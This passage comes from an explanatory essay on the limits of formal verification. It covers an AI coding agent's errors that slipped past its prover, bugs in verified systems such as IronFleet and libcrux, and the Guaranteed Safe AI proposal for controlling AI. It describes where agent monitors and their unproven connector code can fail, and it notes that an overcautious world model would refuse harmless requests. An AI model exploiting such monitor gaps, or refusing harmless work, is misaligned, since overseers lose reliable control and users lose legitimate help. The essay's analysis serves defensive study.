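In Philipp's project, the agent made an error that the prover didn't catch. SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, derives its encryption keys by hashing several items in a fixed order, and the agent swapped two of them. The prover had checked the code only for run-time errors, such as reading past the end of an array, and every check passed. The opening exchange with OpenSSH, a widely used SSH program, also appeared to work, but the first encrypted message failed because the two programs had derived different keys.

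In another module, the agent wrote an encoder that packed two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest version of the encryption scheme. The code passed every proof and the official tests for the smallest version, and only the tests for the larger versions exposed the mistake. In both cases, a check that did not depend on the agent's reading of the standard caught the error.

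Philipp's proof tool checked 49,280 conditions. Philipp estimates that supervising the agents took 20 to 40 times less effort than comparable work by hand. The estimate is based on one module, which took about six hours of supervision compared with six weeks for a junior developer. Philipp still had to review the specifications the agents wrote.

People make mistakes in specifications too. Baumann, Beckert and colleagues had already called specification the new bottleneck in *Lessons Learned From Microkernel Verification* (2012). *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) found errors in the specifications of verified C code, some of them several years old. One specification was meant to define a valid memory buffer but checked the buffer's current length instead of its capacity. It therefore accepted an empty buffer with a stated capacity of 100 bytes and no memory allocated to it.

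Software can detect some bad rules. *Verifying Verified Code* looked for final checks that the program could never reach, since a check that never runs always appears to pass. The Tether team had a model draft its policy, then proved that the policy satisfied seven invariants. This is safer than trusting the draft, but people still had to choose the invariants.

### The years spent on SELinux policies

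Rules can also fail by being too strict to use. SELinux, which the US National Security Agency released in 2000, adds detailed access rules to Linux, such as which files and network ports the web server may use. The kernel enforces these rules whatever account the program runs under. Building the enforcement was easier than writing a policy that ordinary users could tolerate.

In 2004 the developers of Fedora, a version of Linux, tried a strict SELinux policy that covered the whole system. The policy interfered with so much normal software that they released Fedora Core 2 with SELinux off by default. Fedora Core 3, released later that year, turned it on with a "targeted" policy, which confined about a dozen network services and left most other programs unrestricted. Developers then spent years extending the policy to more services. Many administrators still responded to an unexplained failure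 by switching SELinux off.

A tool called audit2allow reads the log of refused actions and writes rules that would permit them. It saves a lot of work, but if one of the refusals stopped an attack, the new rule lets the attack through next time. Deriving an agent's permissions from its past behaviour would have the same problem.

Fedora's developers could write the web server's policy once for everybody because a web server does roughly the same job on every computer, but a coding agent's needs change from task to task.

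### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined how proofs connect to working software. They studied IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of data consistent across several servers. Each had a machine-checked proof. Through code review and testing, the researchers found 16 bugs:

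| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 | Verdi didn't handle line breaks inside a client's data, so a client could hide a second command there |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require the server to ignore a duplicate request |
| Verification tools | 3 | If IronFleet's prover crashed, its build tool reported that the program had passed |

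The researchers demonstrated the IronFleet specification bug by changing seven lines of the server's code so that it no longer removed duplicates. The altered server still passed verification. IronFleet's developers agreed that the specification didn't cover duplicates, but they didn't consider this a bug because they had a different understanding of the property they had proved. A user who shared the researchers' understanding would have relied on a guarantee that the proof didn't provide.

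None of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in more than eight months of searching was in the protocols, the complicated rules by which the servers agree. Users and developers of four unverified systems had reported 12 protocol bugs in a single year. The unverified systems were larger and had many more users, so the totals aren't comparable, but the results are still good evidence that the proofs worked where they applied.

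Most of the bugs were in a few hundred lines of code connecting the verified part to the rest of the system, which suggests testing the same kind of code in an agent's monitor. Examples include Tether's translation of system calls into abstract actions and VeriGuard's extraction of inputs. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing toolkit for such code, and it detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

### Later studies

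Studies of other software have found a similar pattern. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reports that CompCert, a verified C compiler, has had far fewer bugs than ordinary compilers. Most of its bugs were in the unproven last step, which expands and prints the processor's instructions. The bugs that Cai and colleagues found in BCF's proof checker were also in trusted code without a proof.

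Verification doesn't always uncover serious bugs. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) reports that a large effort found no previously unknown memory-safety vulnerabilities, though it did find missing safety annotations and incorrect documentation. Testing had apparently already removed the worst bugs, so the main benefit is a guarantee for the functions that now have proofs.

A 2026 dispute concerned what "verified" should mean to customers. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities that escaped formal verification in two cryptographic libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs. Nine were in code without proofs, and one of these caused real decryption failures in Signal's newer encryption, designed to withstand quantum computers.

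Cryspen, the company behind libcrux, replied in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). Bhargavan wrote that the company always explains what its proofs cover, announced clearer documentation, and said that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, disputes that last claim in *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026).

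By April the critics had counted 16 vulnerabilities. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) says they include wrong specifications, false proofs, unsound axioms and bugs in unverified code. A second paper, *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026), argues that Cryspen's tool for translating Rust code into the prover's language can distort behaviour that matters for security. If so, a proof about the translation may not hold for the original program.

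The two sides partly disagree about where the verified code ends. Whether the bug was inside that boundary makes no difference to someone whose messages fail to decrypt. Likewise, a leak through an unverified connector harms an agent's user as much as a leak through the monitor.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed applying this kind of guarantee to AI systems in general. Their paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describes three components:

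- **World model.** A mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world, including what is uncertain.
- **Safety specification.** A mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable.
- **Verifier.** A procedure that produces a checkable proof that the AI system satisfies the specification according to the world model, or a limit on the probability that it does not.

ModelPlex has this structure on a small scale. Its world model is the equations for a moving car, its specification is that the car must not hit the obstacle, and its verifier is a theorem prover. Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend the approach to systems whose effects are much harder to describe.

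The main objection is that this leaves the hardest work in the first two components. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that a proof gives strong guarantees only about symbols, and that applying it to the physical world requires accurate models and measurements that we mostly don't have. To prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, for example, one would need a model of what it could do in a human body and a mathematical definition of "harmless".

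Dalrymple and colleagues accept that both components are difficult, but argue that a world model can be incomplete if it is cautious, meaning it includes every outcome that might happen and some that can't. The complete tool models in Proof-Carrying Contracts work this way. A specification can likewise rule out particular disasters without defining everything people value. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI systems to help write the models and human experts to check them. They also describe several levels of rigour for each component, so that a partial version can still be useful.

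But if a model of the human body has to allow for every effect that biologists can't exclude, the system may never be able to prove that a new sequence is safe. It would then refuse harmless requests along with dangerous ones. If an AI system writes the model, experts also have to notice what the model left out, which is the same problem VeriGuard has.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has since funded work on the proposal through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple initially directed. Recent results on machine-written proofs help mainly with the verifier. They make it more plausible that a proof could be found once the other two components exist, but they don't provide a model of biology or of how people respond to an email.

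For agents that use software tools, designers can make part of the world model true by design. The Airlock can rely on its model of a payment because the card company refuses any charge above the card's limit. Similarly, a company could give its agent a database that rejects deletions. The statement "this tool never deletes a record" would then depend on a few lines of code that people can inspect.
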